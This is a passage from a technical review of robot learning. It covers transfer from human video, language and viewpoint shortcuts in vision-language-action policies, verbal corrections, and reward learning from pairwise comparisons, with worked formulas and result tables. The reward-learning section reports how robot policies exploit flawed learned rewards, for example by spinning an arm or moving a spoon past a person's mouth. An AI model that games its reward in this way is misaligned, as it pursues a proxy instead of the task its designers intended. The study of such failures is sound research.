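Many systems are designed to hide the human hand, since its appearance can reveal which dataset an image came from. *Phantom* (2025) erases the human arm from each training frame and draws a robot in its place. When the real robot runs, the software draws the same virtual robot over it, because even small differences in colour or texture could affect the policy.

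Editing can introduce new cues. In *Cloak*, Piseno, Tevet and Liu (2026) warn that a drawn robot may clash with the real background and that image generators can add things that aren't there. They instead mask the gripper in the policy's wrist-camera images, where it fills a large part of every frame. The outline of the masked area could still identify the gripper, so they vary it during training. Their policy, trained with one type of gripper, kept most of its performance on a five-fingered hand, while a policy without the masking got much worse. The experiment used no human video, but it shows how much a policy can depend on its gripper's appearance.

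The camera can also mislead the policy. An object of width $\Delta X$ at distance $Z$ appears in the image with width

$$\Delta u = \frac{f\,\Delta X}{Z},$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. A box 20 centimetres wide and 50 centimetres away spans 240 pixels if $f$ is 600, but only 120 if $f$ is 300. A policy that learned to judge distance with the first camera would take the box in the second image to be a metre away. In a test with a kitchen spatula, Li, Prakash and colleagues found that human footage with a badly mismatched scale gave no benefit (25.0% success, against 26.2% with robot data alone), while matching the scale doubled the robot-only rate.

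Matching the cameras at the start isn't always enough, because people and robots move by different amounts and at different speeds, which changes what a body-mounted camera records (*EgoHumanoid-V2*, 2026). The paper's remedies include randomly cropping and rotating the training images. The image-editing check for causal confusion also works for all these cues, if the designer changes only the hand, gripper or image scale in a recorded frame.

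### Whether scale closes the gap

Kareer and colleagues' results suggest that enough varied robot data could make these repairs unnecessary. However, the people they recorded performed each task in repeated episodes, much as a teleoperator would, and the tests mostly required movements the robot had already learned, whereas the air fryer required a new one. Park and colleagues found that further training on 14,548 human and robot episodes helped, but full success reached only 21% for new objects and 57% for the new skill.

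Everyday footage is harder to use. Li, Prakash and colleagues got a success rate of 17.5% with a common design that handles human and robot actions with the same parts of the network. The rate rose to 41.5% when humans and robots each had their own parts. Variety mattered more than the amount of footage. Their 28 hours from natural scenes led to a higher success rate than 145 hours of laboratory footage, which gave 19.4%.

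With the best method tested, policies trained with human video and 250 robot demonstrations per task succeeded in 53.6% of trials, the same rate as policies trained on 500 robot demonstrations alone. The margins of error are about 13 percentage points, so the reduction in robot data could be larger or smaller than half.

Researchers disagree about how much fine movement video conveys. Li, Prakash and colleagues examined failures of robot-only policies, but only in settings where human video had clearly helped. In five of the six tasks, all of these failures were misses by a few centimetres, and human video prevented many of them. *Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos* (2026) found that human video raised success by 20 percentage points on average but mainly improved high-level planning. Grasping accounted for 44% of failures, and policies without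 robot data succeeded only about 20% of the time. *DUO Policy* (2026) therefore uses human video for movement through free space and robot data for precise steps such as insertion, and learns from human interventions when to switch.

Domae and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a much wider range of work: a video mainly specifies a desired change, and each robot needs its own way to produce that change and to correct itself if contact goes wrong. Track2Act, one system they discuss, extracted the desired object motion from video but still needed 400 teleoperated recordings on the target robot to carry it out.

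They sorted 21 groups of methods by what the methods share between robots and where most of the remaining work lies. No group had safe stopping and recovery as its main remaining problem, which they take as a sign that recovery is not yet a central research target. They looked more closely at nine groups and couldn't find counts of safety stops, human interventions or recoveries for seven. A high success rate may therefore depend on people stepping in.

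The review doesn't prove that scale will fail. Its map shows what kind of work remains but doesn't measure how much, and the three researchers who did the sorting all agreed on where that work lay for only 10 of the 21 groups. Domae and colleagues think that enough data on touch, force and recovery might eventually produce skills that different robots can share. Ordinary video contains little of that information, so a robot trained on more footage of boxes and shelves will still need other data to learn how hard to grip.

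## Instructing and correcting robots in words

An instruction tells the robot what the person wants, which it would have to guess from a video. Most recent robot policies take a written instruction as input, but a policy can train on thousands of instructions without learning to use them. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the same vision-language-action model twice on simulated household tasks, once with the instructions and once with them hidden. Across 24 tasks, the version trained with instructions succeeded in 47.8% of trials, and the version trained without them succeeded in 44.6%.

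### How much an instruction can add

If every recording of a table with two boxes carries the instruction "pick up the larger box", anyone who sees the table already knows the instruction, so reading it adds no information.

Information theory makes this exact. Let $v$ be the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. $H(\ell \mid v)$ is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The information that the instruction adds about the action is

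$$I(a; \ell \mid v) = H(\ell \mid v) - H(\ell \mid v, a) \le H(\ell \mid v),$$

because the uncertainty $H(\ell \mid v, a)$ can't be negative. If each scene has only one task, the limit is zero. With two equally likely tasks it is one bit, and if one of the two accounts for 95% of the recordings, it is 0.29 bits.

The same quantity limits how much a policy loses by ignoring the instruction. Suppose training penalizes a policy by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the teacher's action. The lowest possible average penalty is $H(a \mid v, \ell)$ for a policy that uses both inputs and $H(a \mid v)$ for one that uses only the image. The difference between them is $I(a; \ell \mid v)$, so

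$$L_{\text{both}} \le L_{\text{vision}} \le L_{\text{both}} + H(\ell \mid v).$$

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, derive this bound and argue that training will tend to settle on the vision-only policy because it is simpler. The bound itself shows only that the data do little to favor the other policy, so which one training settles on depends on the network.

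Recording two tasks in one scene helps less than the one-bit figure suggests, because the figure applies only until the arm's movement reveals the task. If a recording has 200 frames and the arm is visibly heading for one box after 20, uncertainty about the task averages at most 0.1 bits per frame. A policy that ignores the words predicts the remaining 90% of frames as well as any other policy, but on the robot it guesses a box at the start and continues to that box. The brake-light policy had the same weakness, since its few errors came at the moments that determined what followed.

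### Scenes that give the task away

Lian and colleagues repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. In three of its four suites, each scene has only one task. In the fourth, called Goal, the same arrangement of objects has several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove.

| Suite | Success with instructions | Success without instructions |
|---|---|---|
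| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The Goal suite has ten tasks, so 9.8% is about what a random choice among them would give. The model that received instructions reached 97.4% there, so it learned to use words when the scene didn't determine the task. The other three rows show that a policy can pass those tests without language, so they can't establish whether the policy that received instructions was using them.

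Policies with similar training errors can also behave very differently. On two large collections of real robot recordings, withholding the instructions raised the model's training error only from 0.08 to 0.13. But the policy trained without instructions almost never succeeded in a simulator with different-looking scenes, where the policy trained with them succeeded 55.2% of the time.

Large datasets can have this problem even when they cover many tasks. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined 27 parts of Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings from many laboratories. Each part had far less visual variety than ordinary image datasets, and the parts hardly overlapped. A camera angle or background can therefore reveal which part a recording comes from and which tasks are likely. When told to put a spoon on a towel,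 all three policies tested, which had been trained on this collection, consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the data.

Xing and colleagues also built a simple model of two datasets that share no viewpoints and no tasks, with viewpoint and task independent inside each. If $C$ is the sum of the four entropies (viewpoint and task, in each dataset), the association between viewpoint and task over the combined data, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

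$$\bar{I} = \frac{4}{C + 4}.$$

With one viewpoint and one task in each dataset, $C$ is 0 and the association is perfect. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, every entropy is 2 bits, $C$ is 8 and the association falls to one third. The policy now needs the instruction to choose among the four tasks that go with a viewpoint. But the viewpoint still rules out the other dataset's four tasks with certainty, because viewpoint and task still share one bit of information, even though that bit is now a smaller fraction of the total. Removing that shared bit requires recording the same tasks from the same viewpoints in both datasets.

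Fine-tuning can create the same association on a small scale. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and of another from viewpoint B. When they gave the second instruction with the camera at viewpoint A, the robot carried out the first instruction.

### When scene and instruction disagree

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of that observation on several models. They trained each model on two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from a different viewpoint, then swapped the viewpoints. They counted how often the robot completed the instructed task and how often it went for the bowl paired with that viewpoint in training (the "shortcut rate").

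They also tried a remedy called task scrubbing. During training, a small extra network is trained to identify the task from the image features, while the part of the model that produces those features is trained to prevent this. The instruction then becomes a more stable guide to the task than the image. The table gives averages over three training runs, before and after the remedy.

| Model | Success, swapped viewpoints | Shortcut rate, swapped viewpoints | Success, familiar viewpoints |
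|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| SmolVLA with an older language model | 4% → 64% | 45% → 0% | 37% → 66% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

π0 followed the viewpoint almost every time and SmolVLA never did, but the models were trained on the same demonstrations, so the data alone can't explain the difference. Replacing just the vision-language model inside SmolVLA changed its shortcut rate. A test needs both measures because a policy that never takes the shortcut can still fail nine times out of ten, as SmolVLA's first row shows.

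To find where the cue enters, the researchers used attention knockout, which blocks attention, the mechanism that passes information from one part of a network to another. One layer at a time, they stopped the parts that produce the action from receiving information from the image, the instruction or each other. They then checked whether the internal state moved closer to the state for the instructed task or to the state for the task that matched the viewpoint. In all three models they examined, the image moved the state towards the wrong task in the early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction moved it back in later layers. In the models prone to shortcuts, the instruction's effect in later layers was weak or even in the wrong direction.

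One response to the shortcut is to penalize the model for attending to the image. When Gerigk and colleagues did this, their measure of the instruction's influence rose above 90% in every model, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of the swapped trials and π0.5 in 79%. A designer therefore can't tell which input decides the action from how much attention each one gets.

Scrubbing also worked on a real two-armed robot. In training, a purple cup with a blue towel behind it always went to the left, and a green cup without the towel always went to the right. In swapped trials, the SmolVLA variant with the older language model always followed these cues before scrubbing and always followed the instruction afterward. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose how strongly to scrub partly by how well it worked under swapped conditions. Scrubbing failed in one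 of the three π0.5 runs, where the shortcut rate stayed at about 90%, and no test involved more than two tasks.

### When the words call up a familiar movement

A policy can also follow the instruction and ignore the scene. If a robot learned "pick up the larger box" from recordings in which the larger box always stood on the left, the instruction alone predicts a movement to the left. The earlier inequality also holds with the inputs exchanged, so $I(a; p \mid \ell) \le H(p \mid \ell)$, where $p$ is the target's position. When each named object always stands in one place, the right-hand side is zero, and training does not require the policy to look for the object.

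In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the two shortcuts in six models trained on LIBERO. They either swapped the target with another object or left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object. They recorded where the gripper first closed.

| What guides the arm | Target moved, same instruction | Same scene, different object requested |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | Target's old place | Place of the scene's original target |
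| The instruction | Target's old place | Where the newly requested object stood in its own demonstrations |
| The object's current position | Target's new place | The requested object, where it now stands |

When the target was moved, five models almost always closed the gripper at its old position, and π0.5 reached the moved object in only 42 of 200 trials. In the second test, three models, including SmolVLA, went where the scene's original task would have taken them, while π0, its variant π0-FAST and, in most trials, π0.5 went to the requested object's usual position.

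Here SmolVLA followed the scene and the π models followed the words, almost the reverse of what Gerigk and colleagues found. The two studies trained the models on different sets of tasks, so the shortcut a model learns seems to depend on the data as well as the network. Designers shouldn't assume that a model that passes one test will pass the other.

π0.5 did seem to know where the moved object was. When the researchers moved a wine bottle, the share of attention from the bottle's name to its new position rose from 0% to 30%. In π0.5 the instruction can affect the action by two routes. It can change how the model processes the image, which then guides the arm, or the part that produces the action can read the instruction directly. The researchers blocked each route in turn. They didn't count a reach if the moved object happened to stand in another task's usual place, because the shortcut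 could also have led the arm there.

By this stricter count, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced that to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. So the model was using the image, but the direct route usually overrode it. With the direct route blocked, the model still reached the target in 199 of 200 trials in the original scenes. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the conflict, because both routes led to the same place.

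### Why stronger language can make matters worse

Strengthening an instruction that a policy neglects can make the policy follow it even less. One method for strengthening instructions, CAG, computes the robot's movement with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference. When Zhang, Li and colleagues applied it to π0.5, the model reached for a moved can of soup in only 5 of 50 trials, down from 21. Most of the time, the gripper closed on the butter, which was now where the soup had been.

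For example, if the route through the image pushes the arm 1 unit towards the soup and the direct route pushes it 3 units towards the old place, the instruction's net effect is 2 units in the wrong direction. CAG's recommended setting adds another one and a half times that effect, bringing the total to 5 units.

The researchers therefore amplified the first route and removed the second. In the suite with the lowest reach rate, this raised π0.5's success with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the original LIBERO tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. It didn't help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, because the name hardly directed the model's attention to the right object and so left the method little to amplify.

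LangForce strengthens language during training instead. Its objective rewards actions that make the instruction easier to guess than it would be from the image alone:

$$\log p(\ell \mid a, v) - \log p(\ell \mid v).$$

This works well against the scene shortcut. Lian and colleagues raised success from 55.2% to 66.5% in the simulator with different-looking scenes, and from 71 to 97 out of 120 trials on a real arm that had learned to pick up four vegetables in one scene. But the objective doesn't protect against the instruction shortcut, because a movement to the soup's usual place identifies the instruction just as well as a movement to the soup.

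Results in *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fit this account. When the instruction asked for a different object, LangForce succeeded in an average of 21% of trials and π0.5 in under 1%. When objects moved and the instruction stayed the same, LangForce succeeded in about 7% and π0.5 in about 21%. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the CAG test, which changed only how one model used its instruction. Success rates also depend heavily on the set-up. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured 29.6% for π0.5 with changed instructions on three of the same four suites.

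Giving language more weight can also help. CAG itself raised π0.5's average reach rate from 17.7% to 24.7% on a different set of changed instructions. RSS, a trained method that also strengthens the effect of language, raised the reach rate for moved objects in the suite with the soup from 22.0% to 78.8%. A designer needs to know which shortcut a policy takes before choosing a remedy.

### What one sentence can repair

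People also use words to correct a robot after something has gone wrong. Words can explain a comparison or set out principles for a language model, but a correction refers to something specific the robot has just done, such as closing its gripper too high.

Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, asked which failures such a sentence could repair in a frozen policy, meaning one that receives no further training. One person labelled the failures of π0.5 and another model, OpenVLA-OFT, on 90 LIBERO tasks that neither had trained on. The two models failed in much the same proportions:

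| Failure | Share of failing instructions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood task | 47–50% | Takes the wrong one of several identical bowls |
| Wrong object | 22–25% | Takes a can when asked for milk |
| Badly judged movement | 22–23% | Reaches the right object but grasps too high |
| Abandoned plan | 5–7% | Finishes the first step and stops |

The method corrects only badly judged movements. A person watches one failed attempt and writes a correction such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model turns the sentence into a direction, a rough size and a time window, and the system adds that offset to the policy's commands. The policy doesn't receive the sentence as input, so the correction doesn't depend on how well the policy can interpret language.

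The researchers moved the base of a real robot arm and gave a one-sentence correction for each set of trials that failed. These corrections raised success from 10 to 30 out of 30 trials in each of two tests with a familiar object, and from 2 to 24 out of 30 with a new one. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes failed in all 30 trials with or without a correction, because those tasks needed a plan, which an offset can't provide.

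The simulated results are less impressive. Corrections recovered 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on new ones, though the researchers wrote corrections for only a few of the new tasks. For these counts, they retried only failed attempts and didn't test how many would have succeeded on a second try without help. A correction can also cause failures in attempts that would have succeeded. When they applied one to all 50 attempts at putting a mug in a microwave, it turned 5 of the 9 failures into successes and 8 of the 41 successes into failures.

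Kwon and colleagues also used a vision-language model to write corrections from the same videos. Its corrections recovered no failures in up to ten attempts. They take this as a sign that people supply a sense of size and timing that the model lacked. The next study suggests that this result may depend on what the model is shown.

### Teaching a policy to read corrections

In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) put the correction into the policy's input. They added a hidden offset to a simulated robot's commands, so its hand kept drifting off course. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, used the camera images and a table of commanded and actual movements to write feedback such as "push right, slightly". The policy, Fast-WAM, has one part that models how the scene will unfold and another that produces the movements.

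Adding the feedback to the instruction made the policy worse. With an offset that varied between trials, success fell from 42% to 16%, and even with no offset it fell from 96% to 84%. The policy moved the same way when the researchers gave it the opposite feedback, so it was reacting to the presence of extra text but not to its meaning.

They then trained the policy on attempts that the AI model had corrected, adding one ingredient at a time:

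| Version | Success, constant offset | Success, varying offset |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no feedback | 9% | 42% |
| Untrained, feedback added to the instruction | 0% | 16% |
| Trained, only the movement part reads the feedback | 22% | 53% |
| Plus markers that separate feedback from instruction | 47% | 56% |
| Plus counterfactual feedback | 82% | 80% |
| Same method, eight times as many training episodes | 87% | 84% |

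Counterfactual feedback made the largest difference under both kinds of offset. The researchers replaced the feedback in a recorded situation with a description of another offset and changed the target movement to match. Without this step, each situation came with only one piece of feedback, so the policy could learn the corrected movement from the situation alone. The information bound applies here too, with feedback in place of the instruction. Pairing one situation with several corrections creates more uncertainty about the target movement, which only the feedback can resolve.

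Counterfactuals are easy to produce for this kind of fault, because subtracting a different offset gives the new target. A correction such as "hold it by the handle" would instead need a new demonstration. Subtracting the AI model's estimated offset directly from the untrained policy's commands also worked about as well as using the trained policy, with success rates of 84% and 93%. Training is more useful when nobody can write down how the words should change the commands.

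The AI model's success also qualifies Kwon and colleagues' conclusion about people. Even a model given only the table of movements and no images raised success to 78% and 76%. Measurements may therefore supply much of what a person judges by eye, at least for a steady offset.

When the user asked for a different task after the robot had begun one, the policy completed the new task only 7% of the time. Its training data contained few examples where the arm was well into one task and the instruction was for another. When the robot retraced its movements before following the new instruction, success rose to 91%. In these tests too, the user and the faults were simulated, and the robot stood still for about eight seconds whenever it consulted the AI model.

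### Feedback about colours and places

Feedback can also accompany demonstrations during training. *FOSSIL* (McCallum, Parekh and Suglia, 2025) trained a small network from scratch to fetch and place objects in a grid world. Two-thirds of the demonstrations contained random mistakes. A program judged the actions and gave a reason, and the network received these comments as input. Other versions of the network received a numerical score or no feedback.

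| Feedback on demonstrations with mistakes | Success, unseen target colours | Success, unseen target locations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 2.8% |
| Words | 66.5–69.1% | 13.8–14.6% |
| Scores | 68.0–68.8% | 19.7–21.3% |

The first row shows that seeing mistakes didn't help unless they were marked as mistakes. Words helped a lot with new colours and much less with new locations. McCallum and colleagues suspect that the network couldn't connect words about spatial relations with its visual input. Scores did as well as words on colours and better on locations. The benefit therefore came mostly from identifying which actions were good, and the reasons added little. A larger model that already understood language might benefit more from the reasons.

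The trained network also came to depend on the comments. Its performance collapsed when the researchers removed them or inserted random English sentences. A version trained with both words and scores, which also learned to predict the comments, kept 70–80% of its performance.

### Collecting and testing instructions

Giving several instructions in each scene counters the scene shortcut, and Lian and colleagues recommend collecting such ambiguous scenes deliberately. To counter the instruction shortcut as well, each named object has to appear in several places. With two boxes, four combinations are enough to make both inputs necessary:

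| Larger box | "Take the larger box" | "Take the smaller box" |
|---|---|---|
| On the left | Reach left | Reach right |
| On the right | Reach right | Reach left |

If all four combinations are equally common, a policy that uses only the picture or only the words will choose correctly half the time. Recording 25 demonstrations of each takes little more effort than recording a hundred of one kind. Colour should vary independently of size, and every camera position and room should include all four combinations, or the viewpoint may reveal the task again. The teacher's arm should start from the same position whatever the instruction, so that the first frames don't reveal the task.

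Tests need to make the same two changes one at a time, first giving a new instruction in a familiar scene, then giving a familiar instruction with the target moved. Recording which object the gripper first closes on distinguishes choosing the wrong object from grasping the right one badly. Training a second copy of the policy without instructions shows how much of a benchmark it can solve from the scene alone. One of three otherwise identical π0.5 runs kept its shortcut after scrubbing, so a single training run is weak evidence that a remedy works.

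A policy that has never trained on corrections shouldn't receive them as extra text. If the policy can't be retrained and the error is in distance or timing, converting the correction into an offset on the policy's commands is safer, provided the designer also tests that offset on attempts that already succeed. If the policy can be retrained, the data should pair similar situations with different corrections. The designer can then give the policy opposite corrections from the same starting position and check that the movement reverses.

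## Collecting comparisons of robot behaviour

A person who can't say how a robot should change its movement can often tell which of two attempts was better. The judgement takes little time and no skill with a controller. But as with the red and blue boxes, the data include the choice but not the reason for it.

### From pairs of clips to a policy

Learning from comparisons has four steps, and each can introduce a spurious cue or make one matter more.

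The designer first samples pairs of clips, usually from demonstrations or earlier policies. A reward model trained on these pairs can treat anything that tends to differ between good and bad clips as a sign of quality, even their length. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) cuts every clip to eight frames so that its model can't use length this way.

Next, people judge the pairs, and what looks better to them may not match the designer's idea of success. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared short robot clips. In one kind of pair, most of them preferred the clip with the lower true reward, although the screen displayed both totals. The paper's explanation is that a high-scoring movement can still look clumsy or indirect. But the "true" reward is only a formula, so the volunteers may have noticed something it left out.

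Software can also produce the judgements. Liang and colleagues built comparisons from over a million recordings without asking people for new judgements. Some comparisons pair a success with a failure at the same task. Others pair recordings of two different tasks with an instruction that fits only one, so the right answer depends on the instruction. A third kind pairs a recording with a version that partly runs backwards. This imitates a robot undoing its progress, but a model might learn to recognize reversed video instead of lost progress.

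Engineers then fit the reward model, normally a neural network that can use any feature that helps predict the judgements. Finally, reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour that the reward model scores highest. If the model overrates a feature even slightly, this search can find behaviour with far more of that feature than any clip in the comparisons had.

### Accurate reward models and failing robots

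Tien and colleagues were the first to study this problem systematically, using three simulated tasks. They trained an expert on the true reward for each task, then replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones to produce attempts of varying quality. A program compared the attempts by their true reward, without errors. They trained a small network to learn a reward from 52,326 of these comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to train a policy on that reward. The table gives averages over three runs.

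| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | What the robot learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | Fold its arm and spin |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | Move the spoon past the mouth and behind the head |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | Turn the end of its arm in circles |

The failing policies also scored higher than the successful ones under the learned rewards, so the fault lay in the reward models. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 under that reward, and the one trained on the true reward scored 124.

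The dataset's 52,326 comparisons are all the possible pairs of only 324 attempts, and the 1,770 test pairs come from another 60 attempts produced in the same way. Adding attempts helped with feeding, where success rose from 6% with 40 attempts to 44% with 120 and 60% with 324. In the other two tasks, success never exceeded 10%.

Not every learned reward failed. In a simulated running task, the reward learned from 324 attempts correctly scored the expert well above the policy trained on it, so the policy performed poorly because reinforcement learning failed. The true reward in that task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received as an input.

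### Why the spoon went behind the head

The feeding robot should bring the spoon as close to the mouth as possible. Let $x$ be the spoon's position along a line from front to back, with the mouth at 0 and negative numbers in front of the face. The part of the true reward that depends on distance behaves like $-|x|$. The network learned something closer to the signed distance, $x$.

| Spoon's position | True score, $-\lvert x\rvert$ | Learned score, $x$ |
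|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind the mouth | −20 | +20 |

The two scores agree everywhere in front of the face, and nearly all the attempts approached from the front, so test pairs from the same source couldn't reveal the difference. Reinforcement learning exposed it because the learned score keeps rising as the spoon moves further back.

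The reaching robot's spin came from a much weaker correlation. In the training attempts, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. Suppose the learned score falls by 1 point for every 10 cm from the target and rises by 0.05 points for each unit of speed. If speeds in the training clips vary by only 2 units, this error shifts scores by at most 0.1 points and rarely changes a judgement. But an arm spinning at 100 units gains 5 points, more than the 2 points it loses by staying 20 cm from the target.

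### Distractors, noise and hidden variables

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions to see what made the problem worse. Removing inputs that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy, and each additional one left in made it worse. Removing such inputs didn't help with feeding, because the network had misused the distance from spoon to mouth, which a correct reward needs.

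The policies also got much worse when the researchers simulated a judge who made mistakes according to the Bradley-Terry formula, even though fewer than 3% of the answers were wrong. Accuracy on test pairs stayed high, but some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. Adding comparisons with the same error rate seemed to make the policies worse, although random errors should average out over many judgements. Metz and colleagues found milder effects of noise in their simulations, so the damage probably depends on the task and on how the clips were made.

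Hidden variables had the largest effect. In one version of the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model received information about the food, and 4% when it didn't. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the information mattered for learning the reward but not for carrying out the task. The 97% is well above the 60% in the main experiment, which suggests that these results are sensitive to the set-up.

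In the scratching task, the network had all the information it needed, but that information was spread over many inputs. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. More data, a larger network and fewer distractors didn't help the robot learn this. Performance improved greatly once the researchers added a single input indicating whether a scratch had occurred.

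### What the theory assumes

These failures seem to contradict the proof that unlimited comparisons leave less ambiguity about a reward than other feedback does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) also shows that comparisons can determine the best policy if nothing relevant is hidden and the learner knows how likely a person is to choose each option in every possible pair. Those probabilities fix the total reward of every behaviour up to a constant, which is enough to rank the behaviours.

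Both results require every possible pair, including pairs in which the spoon goes behind the head. The noisy expert in the feeding task rarely produced such attempts. Random actions made it clumsier, but it still generally approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance would look correct however many of those attempts were compared.

The proof about feedback types also assumes known features, whereas the feeding network received 40 numbers, 21 of them distractors, and had to find the right combination. Comparisons of every pair, with the right features, would have ruled out the signed distance. But the network learned its own features, and nothing in the pairs it received favoured different ones.

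*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* measures coverage, the share of the distinct inequalities available in the training environments that the chosen feedback supplies. Random queries covered only a small fraction, while the paper's selective teacher reached full coverage with every type of feedback.

A designer can't list every inequality for a robot that learns from camera images, but can list suspected cues and, for each one, count the pairs in which the better clip has less of it. If the larger box is red in every pair, the count for redness is zero.

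Software can also help choose the clips. Chen and colleagues, who built the key-fetching task with mostly yellow keys, planted spurious cues in six small grid tasks. In three, the agent carries a glass of water that becomes calm when the agent stops. If an agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water looks like the aim.

The method picks the attempt that should most reduce the reward model's uncertainty, then places it in a ranking of earlier attempts. Ranking 20 attempts in strict order gives 190 pairwise comparisons from far fewer questions. In a task with a row of lava to cross, the average return rose from 8.7 to 17.7, mainly because fewer runs learned the wrong goal. In the key-fetching task, it rose only from 10.6 to 11.5. The statistical evidence is weak because each task had only five runs. A wrong answer could also misplace an attempt relative to many others.

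### Adding a reason to each comparison

If a comparison doesn't record why the person preferred a clip, the obvious remedy is to ask them. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReCouPLe, a method that attaches a short reason, such as "the cube is larger", to each comparison.

The method represents everything as lists of numbers of the same length. A trainable network turns a clip $\tau$ into a list $\phi(\tau)$. A language model, which stays fixed, turns the task description into $\theta$ and the reason into $\psi$. The clip's score is the product $\phi(\tau)^\top\theta$. ReCouPLe splits the clip's list into a part that points along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

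$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

Each part contributes separately to the score, with $r_{\parallel} = \phi_{\parallel}^\top\theta$ and $r_{\perp} = \phi_{\perp}^\top\theta$. Training fits the Bradley-Terry formula to $r_{\parallel}$ alone, so the stated reason has to account for the choice. In the strict version, a second term penalizes any difference in $r_{\perp}$ between the two clips. A third term keeps $r_{\parallel}$ from making up the whole score.

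For example, let the reason be $\psi = (1, 0)$ and the task $\theta = (1, 1)$. Suppose the network represents the clip with the large red cube as (0, 1) and the clip with the small blue cube as (0, 0). The total scores differ by 1, so an ordinary reward model gives the person's choice a probability of 73%. But the whole difference lies in the remainder, so $r_{\parallel}$ gives it only 50%, and the second term adds a penalty. Changing the first clip's representation to (1, 0) satisfies both terms.

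This calculation doesn't tie the reason's direction to physical size, though. If the larger cube were red in every comparison, the network could represent redness along that direction and still satisfy every term. Training on several tasks that share a reason but differ in colour rules this out. In the main experiment, the larger cube was red when the robot had to pick or pull it and blue when the robot had to place or push it, so a shared direction that measured redness would give the wrong answer for half the tasks.

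### Results when the colours change

The researchers tested the method in simulation by swapping the colours. Size was the true cause and colour the spurious cue, although one sentence in the paper reverses them. Some reward models received a list of each cube's size, colour and position, and others received camera images. The table shows how often the strict version and the models without reasons scored the correct clip higher, averaged over three runs.

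| Training data | Picking, listed features | Picking, images | Pulling, listed features | Pulling, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 54% | 17% | 87% | 5% |
| Two tasks, no reasons | 60% | 17% | not tested | not tested |
| Two tasks, with reasons | 82% | 71% | not tested | not tested |
| Four tasks, no reasons | 71% | 53% | 91% | 59% |
| Four tasks, with reasons | 77% | 96% | 86% | 98% |

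The rise from 54% to 82% in the first column reflects two changes, because the better model was trained with reasons and on a second task. Compared with a model trained on the same two tasks without reasons, the gain is 22 percentage points. With four tasks, the gain from reasons shrinks to about 7 points, and reasons made the result on the pulling task slightly worse. They could not improve the result on the pushing task, because the four-task model without reasons already reached 100%.

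The evidence from images was much clearer. At 17% accuracy, the reward model favoured the smaller cube in 83% of pairs, as expected if it was following colour. Training on four tasks raised accuracy to 53% without reasons and 96% with them. A simpler method that used the reasons without the projection reached 81%, so the projection accounts for only part of the gain.

A small set of comparisons with reasons worked better than a much larger set without them. With listed features and two tasks, 2,000 comparisons per task without reasons gave 69% accuracy on picking, while 200 with reasons gave 73%. When only a quarter of the pairs came with a reason, accuracy was still 78%, close to the 82% with reasons on every pair.

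The strict version assumes that the two clips differ in little besides the stated reason. Hwang and colleagues also built a looser version, which requires only that the reason account for more of the difference than everything else does. It helped little with picking with listed features (63% with two tasks), but it did best in a test with several possible reasons, where the background colour was the spurious cue. When the backgrounds were swapped in that test, a model without reasons reached 37% and 23% accuracy on two pushing tasks, while the looser version reached 79% and 90%.

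Reasons helped less in a separate test of transfer to a new task without a planted cue. With the strict version, accuracy rose from 55% to 66% on the new task but fell from 89% to 84% on one of the training tasks.

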